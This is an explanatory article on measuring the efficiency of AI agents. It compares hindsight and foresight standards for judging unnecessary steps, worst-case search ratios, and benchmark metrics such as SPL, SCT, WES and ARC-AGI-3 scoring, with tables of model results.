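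The same step can therefore be sensible for an unreliable agent and wasteful for a reliable one. An evaluator needs to estimate how often this agent makes this kind of mistake, which can't be done from a single run. The benefit of a check also depends on how many mistakes it catches. At a 2% mistake rate, a check that catches only half of them has an expected benefit of 1 and just breaks even. A check after submission is worth much less if nobody can change a submitted entry.

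At a 2% mistake rate, the check finds nothing in about 98 of 100 runs and looks useless afterwards. Even in the other two runs, it counts as unnecessary by the hindsight standard, because in the shortest trajectory the agent types the right amount the first time. Yet the hundred checks cost 100 in total and prevent an expected loss of 200.

### Redundancy in plans that branch

The rule for checks requires probabilities, but planning researchers have also defined useless steps for agents that know only which facts are possible, not how likely they are. Tu and colleagues work with *conditional plans*, which contain sensing actions followed by a branch for each result. Their planner never produces a plan that acts after reaching the goal or senses a fact that is already known. They also define the *reduct* of an existing plan, which is the plan with both kinds of useless step removed. One plan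 for the window flips the lock three times when once is enough, and another checks the window a second time before locking it. Both have the same reduct, which is to check once and flip the lock if necessary.

In the invoice run, the reduct would remove the second look at A because the agent already knew what was there. By design, it would keep an irrelevant step such as checking the weather before opening the ledger, because the agent did not already know the weather.

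*Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states* (Tuan, Baral and Son) gives a stricter definition. A *subplan* is what remains of a plan after removing an action or a branch, or replacing a sensing action with one that senses fewer facts. A plan is *redundant* if one of its subplans still guarantees the goal, given only what the agent knows at the start. This definition extends irreducibility from sequences to branching plans, and it would remove the weather check.

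The running example is a drive to Evanston. The driver plans to check the traffic, go to the corner of Western and Belmont, and then take Western if traffic is light, or Belmont and then Ashland if it is bad. On a day with light traffic, the recorded trajectory consists of checking the traffic, going to the corner, and taking Western. The last two steps would reach Evanston without the check, so the check fails the deletion test and counts as unnecessary. The plan still needs the check, because without it the driver would not know which route to take and the plan would no longer guarantee arrival.

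The same is true of opening A in the invoice task. The recorded run would still succeed without it, but a policy that never opened A would fail whenever the invoice was there. An evaluator normally sees only the branch the agent followed, but could see others by moving the invoice to a different folder and running the agent again.

### Worst cases and competitive ratios

When the probabilities are unknown, the usual measure is the *competitive ratio*. This is the number of steps the agent takes divided by the number needed by someone who knows the hidden facts, in the worst case over everything those facts might be. In the invoice task, any fixed search order may take 8 steps instead of 5, so the best ratio for a fixed order is 1.6. An agent that chooses its order at random averages 6.5 steps wherever the invoice is, which gives an expected ratio of 1.3.

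The ratio can be much larger when the agent has to retrace its steps. In the *cow-path problem*, a cow stands on a line and must find a haystack that could be at any distance of at least 1 in either direction. *A Nearly Tight Lower Bound for the d-Dimensional Cow-Path Problem* (2022) describes the standard solution, which is to walk 1 unit one way, return, walk 2 units the other way, return, and keep switching sides and doubling the distance. Suppose the cow turns back after 8 units, just before reaching the haystack. It returns to the start, walks 16 units the other way and comes back before trying the first side again. In total, it walks about 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 8 = 70 units to reach a haystack about 8 units away, a ratio of about 8.75. For more distant haystacks, the worst-case ratio approaches 9, and no deterministic method can guarantee a lower one.

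Ma and Yin (2026), in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm*, give the general formula. For *w* paths that meet only at the start, the best deterministic ratio is

1 + 2w^w / (w − 1)^(w−1)

Without random choices, the best worst-case ratio of distance walked to the shortest distance is 9 for two paths, 14.5 for three and about 20 for four. Random choices can lower the expected ratio for two paths to about 4.59. So even a searcher using the best non-random method can have a hindsight efficiency of 1/9 on two paths, with most of its walking over ground it has already covered.

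Agents also have to turn back when a route proves to be closed. In the *Canadian traveller problem*, the traveller has a map but learns that a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) cites a proof by Westphal that, if up to *k* roads may be blocked, every deterministic strategy has some map on which the traveller covers at least 2*k* + 1 times the length of the shortest open route. If four separate 10 km roads lead to the same town and three are blocked at the far end, an unlucky traveller who tries the blocked roads first drives 20 km out and back on each, then 10 km on the open one. The total is 70 km, seven times the minimum, which matches the bound for *k* = 3.

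*Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (2022) describes a simple strategy that achieves this bound. The traveller returns to the start after each blockage and takes the shortest route not yet known to be blocked. No route the traveller tries can be longer than the shortest open one, because otherwise the traveller would have chosen the open one first. Each of the at most *k* failed attempts therefore adds no more than twice the length of the shortest open route, and the final trip adds no more than that length once.

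The best achievable ratio also depends on the shape of the map. On grids of equal-length streets without holes, it grows only in proportion to the square root of *k*, presumably because a detour is usually nearby. An agent that finds an export function disabled or a web page offline is in much the same position as the traveller. How much backtracking an evaluator should excuse depends on how many such obstacles there could have been and how easy they were to get around.

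A weakness of competitive ratios as a standard for agents is that they measure only the worst case. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Jin (2018), in *Best-of-two-worlds analysis of online search*, point out that infinitely many strategies for searching a line achieve the optimal ratio of 9, although some should do better than others in practice. They propose an additional measure, under which a strategy that explores more aggressively outperforms doubling. An evaluator who excused every run within nine times the minimum would excuse a lot of waste in easy cases.

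*Regret* is the number of steps the agent takes minus the hindsight minimum. A faultless search through the four folders has an average regret of 1.5 steps and a worst case of 3. Unlike an efficiency ratio, regret does not depend on how much routine work surrounds the search. If the task also required 46 fixed steps of data entry, the worst-case ratio would rise from 5/8 (0.63) to 51/54 (0.94) although the search was no better, while the worst-case regret would stay at 3. Regret still compares the agent with someone who knew where the invoice was, so an evaluator measuring avoidable waste has to subtract the 1.5 extra steps that even the best policy takes on average.

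### Holding luck fixed

Chance can affect a run even when there is nothing to search for. Suppose the ledger program crashes once during the invoice run. If the evaluator deletes the second look at A and runs the task again, the program will probably not crash. The new run will be shorter, partly because it happened to avoid the crash.

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) study counterfactuals that keep the random factors of the original run fixed. They infer which hidden factors could have produced the observed events, then change an action and calculate what would have happened with those same factors. The answer is usually a range, because frequencies alone do not determine it. For example, knowing that 10% of runs crash does not tell us whether a particular crash would still have happened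 if the agent had acted differently.

Ignoring uncertainty about which causal model is correct can lead to bad conclusions. In the Frozen Lake test environment, policies that relied on one commonly assumed causal model had an average worst-case value of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for policies designed to work under every compatible model.

Lally and colleagues look for the fewest changed actions that would have led to a better result, rather than the fewest actions. Their counterfactual runs are as long as the original, so a change replaces an action instead of removing it. In one grid example, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most counterfactual runs, but would never have got it to the goal. Changing two would have got it to the goal in over 60% of them. A run that has already reached its goal needs zero changes to succeed, even if it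 took fifty steps and could have taken five.

One can also reverse the method to find the fewest changes that would have made a successful run fail. This identifies actions that the success depended on, which is closer to judging necessity, but it does not reveal a shorter route.

### The case for each standard

The main advantage of the hindsight standard is that other people can check it. Two evaluators who agree on the task and the success condition will agree on the minimum if they can compute it, and neither has to decide what the agent believed. The standard also works better for comparing agents than for judging individual steps. Suppose two agents face the same large set of tasks, the evaluator assigns the hidden facts at random, and both agents always succeed. Luck then averages out, and unavoidable searching adds the same number of steps per task for both agents. If one agent has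 an average regret of 2 steps and the other has 3.5, the second takes an average of 1.5 more avoidable steps per task. This comparison must use regret rather than ratios, and it fails if the agents succeed at different rates. It also fails if the hidden facts are fixed, because an agent may then have learned where the answers are.

The hindsight standard works poorly for judging a single run, and using it to decide which steps an agent should stop taking would tend to discourage looking and checking.

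The foresight standard avoids this problem but requires the evaluator to choose a *prior*, the probabilities the agent should have started with. Suppose that offices of this kind keep invoices in folder D 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. A search that begins with D then opens 1.6 folders on average, and one that begins with A and then tries D opens 2.2. Opening A first now has an expected excess of 0.6 steps, compared with zero when the probabilities were equal. The verdict on the step therefore depends on whether the evaluator thinks the agent should have known how offices file their invoices. Using the agent's own beliefs would not solve the problem, since absurd beliefs could justify almost any step.

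The foresight standard is also hard to compute. A policy for the tiger problem with four steps to go must specify an action for each of 15 possible situations. With three available actions, there are 3^15, or about 14 million, policies. Kaelbling and colleagues give methods that discard most of them, but realistic tasks are far larger. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that approximate planners based on simulated runs often give too little attention to information-gathering actions, because the reward for those actions comes later. An evaluator who used such a planner as the reference could penalize useful information-gathering steps.

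People who judge steps by eye also find it hard to ignore the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, although both versions gave the same information about the risks. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway.

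Someone who reads the invoice run to the end knows that A and B held nothing useful, and may well judge those steps more harshly than someone who stopped reading at step 2. Hiding the later steps would prevent this, but it would also hide some legitimate evidence. The students in Baron and Hershey's studies knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, but an evaluator of an AI agent often lacks some of what the agent knew. If the invoice turns up in C, the evaluator may reread the task and notice a line in the instructions that pointed there. In that case the agent could have inferred the right folder, and opening A was a mistake even by the foresight standard.

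## Benchmarks that compute the shortest path

In a simulated building, the evaluator has the floor plan even if the agent does not, so a program can calculate the shortest route from start to goal. Researchers have judged navigation agents in hindsight against this route since at least 2018, and evaluators of software agents later adopted their formula.

### Success weighted by path length

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out a working group's recommendations for testing agents that move through three-dimensional spaces. Their main measure is *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

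SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The sum runs over all *N* test episodes. *Sᵢ* is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode *i* and 0 if it fails. *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, going around walls, and *pᵢ* is the length of the path the agent took. For a single episode, the formula gives Roitman's efficiency ratio, measured in distance instead of steps.

Anderson and colleagues work through three cases:

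| Agent | Success rate | Efficiency when it succeeds | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves half the episodes by the shortest path | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solves all of them at twice the shortest length | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solves half of them at twice the shortest length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first two agents get the same score, although one fails half the time and the other never does. A reader who also has the success rate can tell them apart by dividing SPL by it, which gives the average efficiency on successful episodes.

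To succeed, the agent must also announce that it has finished, so if it reaches the goal without recognizing it and keeps walking, the extra distance counts against it.

The max in the formula caps the ratio at 1, which it could otherwise exceed because the agent only has to get close to the goal. In one set of test scenarios, the agent may stop 0.4 metres short of a goal that can be as little as 1 metre away. At that distance, an agent can succeed by walking 0.6 metres, but one that walks the full metre also gets a perfect score.

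### A map the agent does not have

Anderson and colleagues call SPL a stringent measure and expect 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex environments that the agent has not seen before. By that standard, an agent can navigate well and still walk twice the minimum. The evaluator calculates *ℓ* from a map, but the agent may have to look into several wrong rooms before it finds the goal. Similarly, a faultless search through the four folders had an average efficiency of only 0.79. SPL does not show how much of the shortfall the agent could have avoided.

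The working group suggests measuring people's SPL on the same tasks. People lack the map too, so their score roughly indicates how much searching a task requires. Evaluators can also let the agent explore before the test, for 500 or 1,000 metres, for example, and report its SPL for each amount of exploration. The more the agent has explored, the less of its remaining excess distance can be explained by not knowing the building. SPL doesn't count this exploration, so the evaluator has to report it separately.

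The amount of searching also depends on how the evaluator describes the goal. An agent told to find "a refrigerator" may need to search the whole home, while an agent given the goal's coordinates at least knows which direction to go. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) cites an SPL above 0.91 for an agent given coordinates, so a score of 0.5 would be poor on that task.

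### The shortest path may not be the fastest

Yokoyama and colleagues object that SPL rewards the wrong kind of movement. A robot that can steer while driving may get around a corner fastest by taking a wide curve, but SPL favours a robot that hugs the corner, even if it has to stop and turn on the spot. Pausing and turning on the spot add no distance, so SPL does not penalize them at all. Their alternative is *success weighted by completion time*:

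SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

*C* is the time the agent took and *T* is the shortest possible time, given how the robot can move.

Some of the trained agents could only drive forward or turn at any one time, while others could do both at once. All had the same top speeds. On the 87% of test episodes that every agent solved, the agents that had to stop and turn had higher SPL (about 0.95 against 0.90) but lower SCT (about 0.72 against 0.88 to 0.94). In 12 runs with a real robot in an apartment, the version that could curve travelled slightly further (7.0 metres against 6.8) but took 48 seconds instead of 74.

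The fastest time is harder to compute than the shortest distance. Yokoyama and colleagues estimate it with a program that samples random positions and joins them with arcs, and the estimate approaches the true minimum only as the number of samples grows. If the program misses the fastest route, *T* is too long and the scores are too high. They also score both kinds of robot against the curving robot's *T*. This compares their speed fairly, but a robot that cannot curve will lose points even if it makes every decision perfectly. To judge whether an agent's steps were necessary, an evaluator should build the reference only from actions that the agent could take.

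### Approximate shortest paths in Minecraft

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents in Minecraft reconstructions of 30 real places, including the White House and Midtown Manhattan. Each of the 180 tasks lists places to visit in order. The agents can consult a map but cannot see the exact coordinates of their targets or use automatic navigation.

Cao and colleagues compute the reference lengths by turning each place into a graph of possible positions and running A\* search on it. A\* finds the shortest path in the graph, but the graph only approximates the game. Its points lie half a block apart horizontally, which can force a path to zigzag where a player could walk straight. On a grid that allows eight directions of movement, for instance, a path can be up to 8% longer than the straight line. The graph also leaves out swimming, jumps across gaps and transport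 that players operate with buttons, so the reference is too long wherever one of these offers a shortcut.

The agent's measured path is approximate too, because the evaluator records its position only about once a second. If the agent walks two blocks north and two blocks east between recordings, the evaluator measures a straight line of 2.8 blocks instead of the 4 blocks walked. All these errors make agents look more efficient than they are. The graph's simplified obstacles could have the opposite effect if they let the reference path through a gap that is too narrow for a player. All models share the same reference paths, so the errors probably affect comparisons between models less than the scores themselves.

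| Model | Success rate | SPL | SPL ÷ success rate | Decisions per task | Blocks travelled per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 106 | 1,033 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 251 | 1,052 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max effort) | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 243 | 2,020 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 306 | 1,252 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 410 | 620 |
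| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 363 | 1,327 |

SPL counts distance but not decisions, and the two measures of efficiency give very different results. Astra and Opus 5.5 travelled about equally far, but Opus 5.5 made 2.4 times as many decisions. Gemini travelled least and made the most decisions, over half of them during long spells in which it barely moved. It often spent these spells checking the map and processing screenshots.

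But some of the looking around that SPL ignores is useful. In the Hagia Sophia, Astra turned on the spot in a passage and saw stairs that led towards its target. Opus 5 walked up to a door at the end of the same passage and went back outside. A measure of distance doesn't penalize an agent for looking around when that helps, but it also misses the times when it doesn't.

Cao and colleagues also drew a planned route on the ground for two of the weaker models, which helps show how much of the inefficiency comes from not knowing the way. DeepSeek's SPL fell by 1.9 percentage points and GLM-5.3-Flash's rose by 1.2, while neither model's success rate improved. These models evidently had trouble following a route even when they could see it, so the hindsight standard can't be the main reason for their low scores. The stronger models might have gained more from seeing the route.

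### Tool use: a solution in place of a minimum

Most software tasks have no map from which to calculate the shortest route, so *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference solution instead. It gives the agent 117 tools and has 53 tasks in geographic analysis, such as finding the hottest neighbourhoods in a city. The researchers wrote a chain of tool calls for each task. The chains average 6.7 calls, and the longest has 17. The researchers checked that each chain's output matched earlier solutions, and experts reviewed the chains for redundant calls.

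These checks show that each chain is adequate and probably has no obvious waste, but not that it is the shortest.

The efficiency score has the same form as SPL, except that it covers only successful tasks:

efficiency = reference calls / max(reference calls, agent's calls)

In navigation, the max mostly deals with small differences near the goal, but it can hide a serious error when someone wrote the reference by hand. Suppose the reference has 8 calls, and one agent does the task in 5 while another makes all 8. Both score 1. Without the max, the first agent would score 1.6, and the evaluator would see that the reference was too long. If 5 is the true minimum, the second agent's efficiency is 0.63, not 1.

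Without the max, though, a score of 1.6 on a task with a bad reference can offset a score of 0.4 on another task, for an average of 1. An evaluator could keep the max and also report how often agents beat the reference.

The score also depends on the method of averaging. Yu and colleagues report both the average of the per-task scores and a pooled score, which divides the total reference calls by the total calls the agents made. In the pooled score, a task with fewer calls than the reference is counted as having the reference number. With one agent design, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87% by the first method and 63% by the second. The gap suggests that a few very long runs accounted for many of the extra calls.

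An evaluator who builds the task environment can sometimes calculate a minimum for tool use too. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) defines the minimum as the trajectory that uses the fewest resources while succeeding with at least a chosen probability. Under this definition, the minimum can include a safety check. If the invoice agent mistypes the amount 2% of the time and the evaluator requires 99% reliability, the five-step route is not reliable enough, and adding a check that catches the mistakes raises the minimum to six steps. The visits to folders A and B still count as excess.

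*Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, rejects SPL because nobody knows the minimum number of steps for its tasks. Instead, it divides the agent's score on each task by the number of steps the agent took. Without a reference length, short tasks dominate the average. Cutting a successful run from 10 steps to 9 raises the result about a hundred times as much as cutting one from 100 steps to 99. The measure can also reward giving up early, since an agent that does half the task in 20 steps scores higher than one that does all of it in 93.

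### Actions that no shortest route contains

An evaluator with a complete map can also calculate Roitman's redundancy rate by checking which of the agent's moves lie on no shortest route. A move from position *s* to position *s′* lies on a shortest route if

distance(start, s) + length of the move + distance(s′, goal) = distance(start, goal)

This test is usually stricter than comparing lengths. Suppose the shortest route to a goal takes 10 moves, and an agent takes a route of 11 that shares only the first and last moves with it. The agent's efficiency is 10/11, or 0.91, but its redundancy rate is 9/11, or 0.82. The agent wasted only one move, so a high redundancy rate does not necessarily mean a lot of waste.

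The redundancy rate can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent in a five-move corridor takes one step back and then repeats the step forward. It makes seven moves, two more than necessary, but only the step back counts as redundant, because the repeated step also appears in the shortest route. To catch the repetition, the evaluator would have to match each move in the optimal trajectory to only one of the agent's moves.

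An evaluator with only one written solution cannot tell whether an action belongs to another optimal trajectory. Yu and colleagues measure what share of the tools an agent used appear in the reference chain, so an equally short chain of different tools would score poorly.

### What to do with failed runs

SPL gives a failed run a score of zero. Yu and colleagues exclude failed runs, as does *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents. Excluding them avoids mixing success with efficiency, but it can overstate the efficiency of an agent that solves only short tasks.

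Suppose a benchmark has five short tasks that each require at least 4 steps and five long tasks that each require at least 20. Agent A solves each short task in 5 steps but fails every long one at the 50-step limit. Agent B solves each short task in 5 steps and each long one in 30.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps, successful runs only | 5 | 17.5 |
| Mean efficiency, successful runs only | 0.80 | 0.73 |
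| Mean efficiency, failures count as zero | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Mean steps in successful runs ÷ success rate | 10 | 17.5 |
| Steps in all runs ÷ number of successes | 55 | 17.5 |
| Mean steps on tasks that both solved | 5 | 5 |

Agent A looks better on both measures that exclude failures, although B is just as efficient on the short tasks and also solves the long ones. Dividing by the reference length reduces the bias but does not remove it if agents waste more steps on harder tasks.

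Similar problems occur in real benchmarks. In *Mine Odyssey*, Astra has a higher SPL than Opus 5.5. If failures are left out, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Astra, and Gemini matches Astra despite solving only 27% of the tasks. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) reports that agents specialized for phone screens take short routes on the tasks they solve but solve far fewer tasks. In *GeoAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3 was 99% efficient when it planned every call in advance, but its maps scored 3.8 out of 100. When it could react to the result of each call, its efficiency fell to 90% and its maps scored 65.

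Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Plan*, try to correct the bias by dividing the mean number of steps in successful runs by the success rate. On a set of planning tasks, the rival method HiPlan averaged 13.5 steps in its successful runs and M-Plan averaged 15.4, but HiPlan solved only 22% of the tasks while M-Plan solved 53%. Dividing by the success rate gives 60.7 for HiPlan and 29.2 for M-Plan.

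This correction still favours agent A in the example, because it treats failed runs as being as long as the average successful run, when they are often much longer. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, three of the agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones. The averages that Liu, Yuan and colleagues report imply that failed runs lasted about 30 steps with both methods. Dividing the steps in all runs by the number of successes gives about 119 steps per success for HiPlan and 42 for M-Plan.

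That figure measures well how much effort each success takes, but it does not show whether the steps in a successful run were necessary. Comparing agents on the tasks they all solved, as Yokoyama and colleagues did, is better for that purpose. But one weak agent can shrink that set to the easiest tasks, so the comparison may provide little information about efficiency on hard ones.

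## Benchmarks that compare agents with human step counts

Evaluators can't compute the shortest way to complete a task in a desktop program as they can compute the shortest route from a floor plan, and a solution written by hand may miss a shortcut. Many evaluators therefore count the steps that people take, as Han and colleagues did for ride-booking. The reference length then depends on whom they choose, because someone who knows where every menu item is will set a stricter standard than someone who has never seen the program.

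### Routes from people who know the answer

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks on real computers, such as changing a browser setting or filling in a spreadsheet. OSWorld-Human, by Abhyankar and colleagues, records a human route for each task. Most tasks came with a source that explained how to do them, often an answer in an online forum. The annotators translated these explanations into the clicks and key presses that OSWorld allows. If the source was missing or ambiguous, they worked out the steps themselves.

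Two graduate students in computer science built the collection in two passes and checked each other's work. The team then performed every trajectory in OSWorld's virtual machine to confirm that it passed. The annotators used keyboard shortcuts, which they expected a typical user to know. They avoided scripts except in tasks about the operating system or when the source used one.

These routes are adequate, and the annotators tried to make them as short as a person could. An agent that writes a script might still need fewer steps. The team's revisions also suggest that the first routes were not minimal. Tasks in the code editor VS Code averaged 6.3 steps in the first version of the paper and 3.6 in a later draft by Abhyankar and colleagues. For the image editor GIMP, the average fell from 4.6 to 2.8. The annotators may have found shorter routes or changed how they counted. Shorter reference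 routes should have lowered the agents' scores, but the scores are identical in the two versions, so those in the draft were probably still calculated from the longer routes.

Each task has two reference lengths. The *single-action* length counts every action. The *grouped-action* length counts actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. In the first version, grouping cuts the average for spreadsheet tasks from 13.6 steps to 5.9. For tasks in the email program Thunderbird, it cuts the average only from 9.6 to 8.8, presumably because more of the actions there change what is on the screen.

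### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues score successful and failed runs separately:

WES⁺ = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × hᵢ / aᵢ

WES⁻ = −(1/n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ) × aᵢ / S

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the agent succeeds at task *i* and 0 if it fails. The human route has *hᵢ* steps, the agent took *aᵢ*, and *S* is the most steps the agent may take. WES⁺ works like success weighted by path length, but with a human step count in place of the shortest distance and no cap at 1. WES⁻ penalizes failures more the longer they take, from almost nothing if the agent gives up immediately to a full point if it uses all *S* steps.

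Abhyankar and colleagues applied both scores to the published runs of 16 agents. Here are six of them, with the single-action WES⁺ divided by the success rate to show average efficiency in successful runs:

| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | WES⁺, single | WES⁺, grouped | Efficiency when successful | WES⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% | 0.56 | −0.22 |
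| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 0.68 | −0.26 |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.3% | 13.3% | 8.2% | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 0.63 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4, reading a text description of the screen | 15 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.70 | −0.29 |

GPT-4 has the highest efficiency of the six when it succeeds, but it solves only about one task in eight, and those are probably among the easiest. InfantAgent and Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 solve about the same share of tasks, but InfantAgent's successful runs are much longer relative to the human routes. All of these agents are now far out of date.

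WES⁻ is hard to compare between agents with different step limits. UI-TARS-1.5 had a limit of 100 steps, and Agent S2 with Gemini had 50. UI-TARS-1.5 scores slightly better even though it took more steps to fail. Dividing each score by the share of failed tasks shows that its failed runs averaged about 38 steps and Agent S2's about 22. Abhyankar and colleagues think it fairest to use each agent's own limit, since an agent with a higher limit may take more steps.

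### How many times too long?

The first version of the paper reports that the leading agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The later draft's abstract gives 1.5 to 2.4, and the version published at MLSys 2026, a machine learning systems conference, gives 2.7 to 4.3. These figures differ mainly because they were calculated by dividing the success rate by different scores.

For Agent S2 with Gemini, the success rate of 41.4% is 1.5 times its single-action WES⁺ and 2.4 times its grouped-action WES⁺. The 1.4 to 2.7 range roughly matches the single-action ratios of the six agents that worked from screenshots alone, which run from 1.5 (Agent S2 with Gemini) to 2.7 (InfantAgent). In the MLSys version, Abhyankar and colleagues divide 41.4% by scores of 15.6% for single actions and 9.6% for grouped actions, which gives 2.7 and 4.3. Those scores include a penalty for failed runs,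 so an agent that failed often would have a multiple above 1 even if all its successful runs matched the human route exactly.

So 2.7 and 4.3 do not mean that successful runs were that many times as long as the human routes. The figure of 1.5 comes closer, but it can understate the average. Suppose an agent has two successful runs, one as long as the human route and the other four times as long. Its runs average 2.5 times the human length. Their efficiencies are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625, and 1 divided by 0.625 is only 1.6. An evaluator who wants the average multiple should calculate each run's multiple and average those directly.

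### Loops in failed runs

Abhyankar and colleagues also ran GTA1 on 39 tasks to study its failures. This agent uses one model to plan each action and another to find the right place on the screen. In failed runs of more than 50 steps, looping accounted for 66% of the steps.

The draft by Abhyankar and colleagues describes one cause. GTA1 was trying to open a folder in VS Code, and its planning model correctly decided to click the blue "Open" button. The second model could not find the button's coordinates, so GTA1 kept trying the same step and failed after 100 steps. About 23% of its failures followed this pattern. GTA1 also had no quick way to return to the last good state after a mistake, so it tried to undo the damage with new actions, which added steps.

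A human reference length doesn't help judge these runs, because they never reached the goal. The foresight standard is more useful. The first click on the wrong spot may have been a reasonable attempt, but after several identical clicks with no effect, the agent had good evidence that another would fail too. Any measure that covers only successful runs leaves out this kind of waste.

### Longer runs and higher success on the web

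*An Illusion of Progress?* compares web agents with people on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. For each successful run, it divides the agent's step count by the human reference step count, then averages these ratios, so higher numbers are worse. Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, averaged 2.6, while the other agents averaged about 1.0. Operator also solved the most tasks, and the researchers concluded that its extra steps were exploration that helped it succeed. Newer agents have since replaced all those in the study.

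That explanation is plausible, but the ratios could also differ because the agents solved different tasks. If Operator still took 2.6 times as many steps as humans on the tasks that all the agents solved, its extra exploration on those tasks was not needed for success, though the agent might have had no way to predict that.

The other agents' average also shows that a person's step count is not necessarily the minimum. If an agent's average is 1.0, any run longer than the human one must have been offset by shorter runs.

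*Odysseys* divides an agent's score on each task by the number of steps it took, which requires no human step count or other reference length. The score comes from a rubric, a checklist of what the agent should have accomplished. An agent that meets 60% of the rubric in 30 steps scores 0.02 per step. Evaluators can use this figure to compare how much two agents get done per step on the same task, but not to judge whether 30 steps was too many. A human step count would give them a reference for that judgment.

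### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark that treats efficiency as part of intelligence. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

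An action is any input the player submits that affects the game, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. The foundation counts exploratory actions the same way as actions that carry out a plan, because it wants to measure how efficiently a player learns a new game as well as how efficiently it plays.

The score for a completed level is

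level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where *h* is the human baseline for that level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took. With a baseline of 10 actions, the scores are as follows:

| Agent's actions | Score without squaring | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 111% | 115% (capped) |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

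The formula was inspired by success weighted by path length. The foundation added the square because it thought half credit was too generous for an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring also increases the penalty for exploration. Suppose a person takes 4 actions to learn how a level works and 6 to solve it. If an agent takes 8 actions to learn and also needs 6 to solve the level, its score is (10/14)², or 51%.

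An agent may never reach the bottom row of the table, because the foundation planned to limit costs by stopping an agent once it had used five times as many actions as a person on any level. An agent that completes a level just before the cutoff scores about 4% on it, while one that would have needed a few more actions scores zero.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number. In a game of five levels, the last level counts for 5/15 of the score and the first for only 1/15, since a player can sometimes pass the first by luck. The score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In ARC Prize's example, an agent that completes the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses.

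### From the second-best player to the median

At first, the baseline for each level was the action count of the second-best person who played it. About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and no one played the same game twice. The foundation chose the second-best player to exclude one exceptional run while keeping the standard demanding.

In April 2026 it replaced this baseline with the median and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without being able to tell which option was better, and the wrong choice made the minimum action count impossible to reach. A baseline close to the best run penalized players for that bad luck. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every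 level but one still ended up below 100%.

The baseline is now the *upper median* of the action counts of players who completed the level. If four or five players completed it, the baseline is the third-lowest count. The change has no effect when only two or three did, because the baseline is still the second-lowest count. ARC Prize lists five of the 25 public games as completed by only two or three people. In those games, the baseline is unchanged on the last level, which has the most weight.

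The new cap also lets an agent make up for a weak level with strong ones. A score of 100% therefore no longer requires matching or beating the median player's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. An agent that scores 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 70% on the last one to reach 100% overall. It could get that 70% with almost 20% more actions than the baseline.

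### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score of any leading model, at 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%. Changes to the scoring rules explain little of the later rise in scores, since ARC Prize estimated that they added about half a percentage point.

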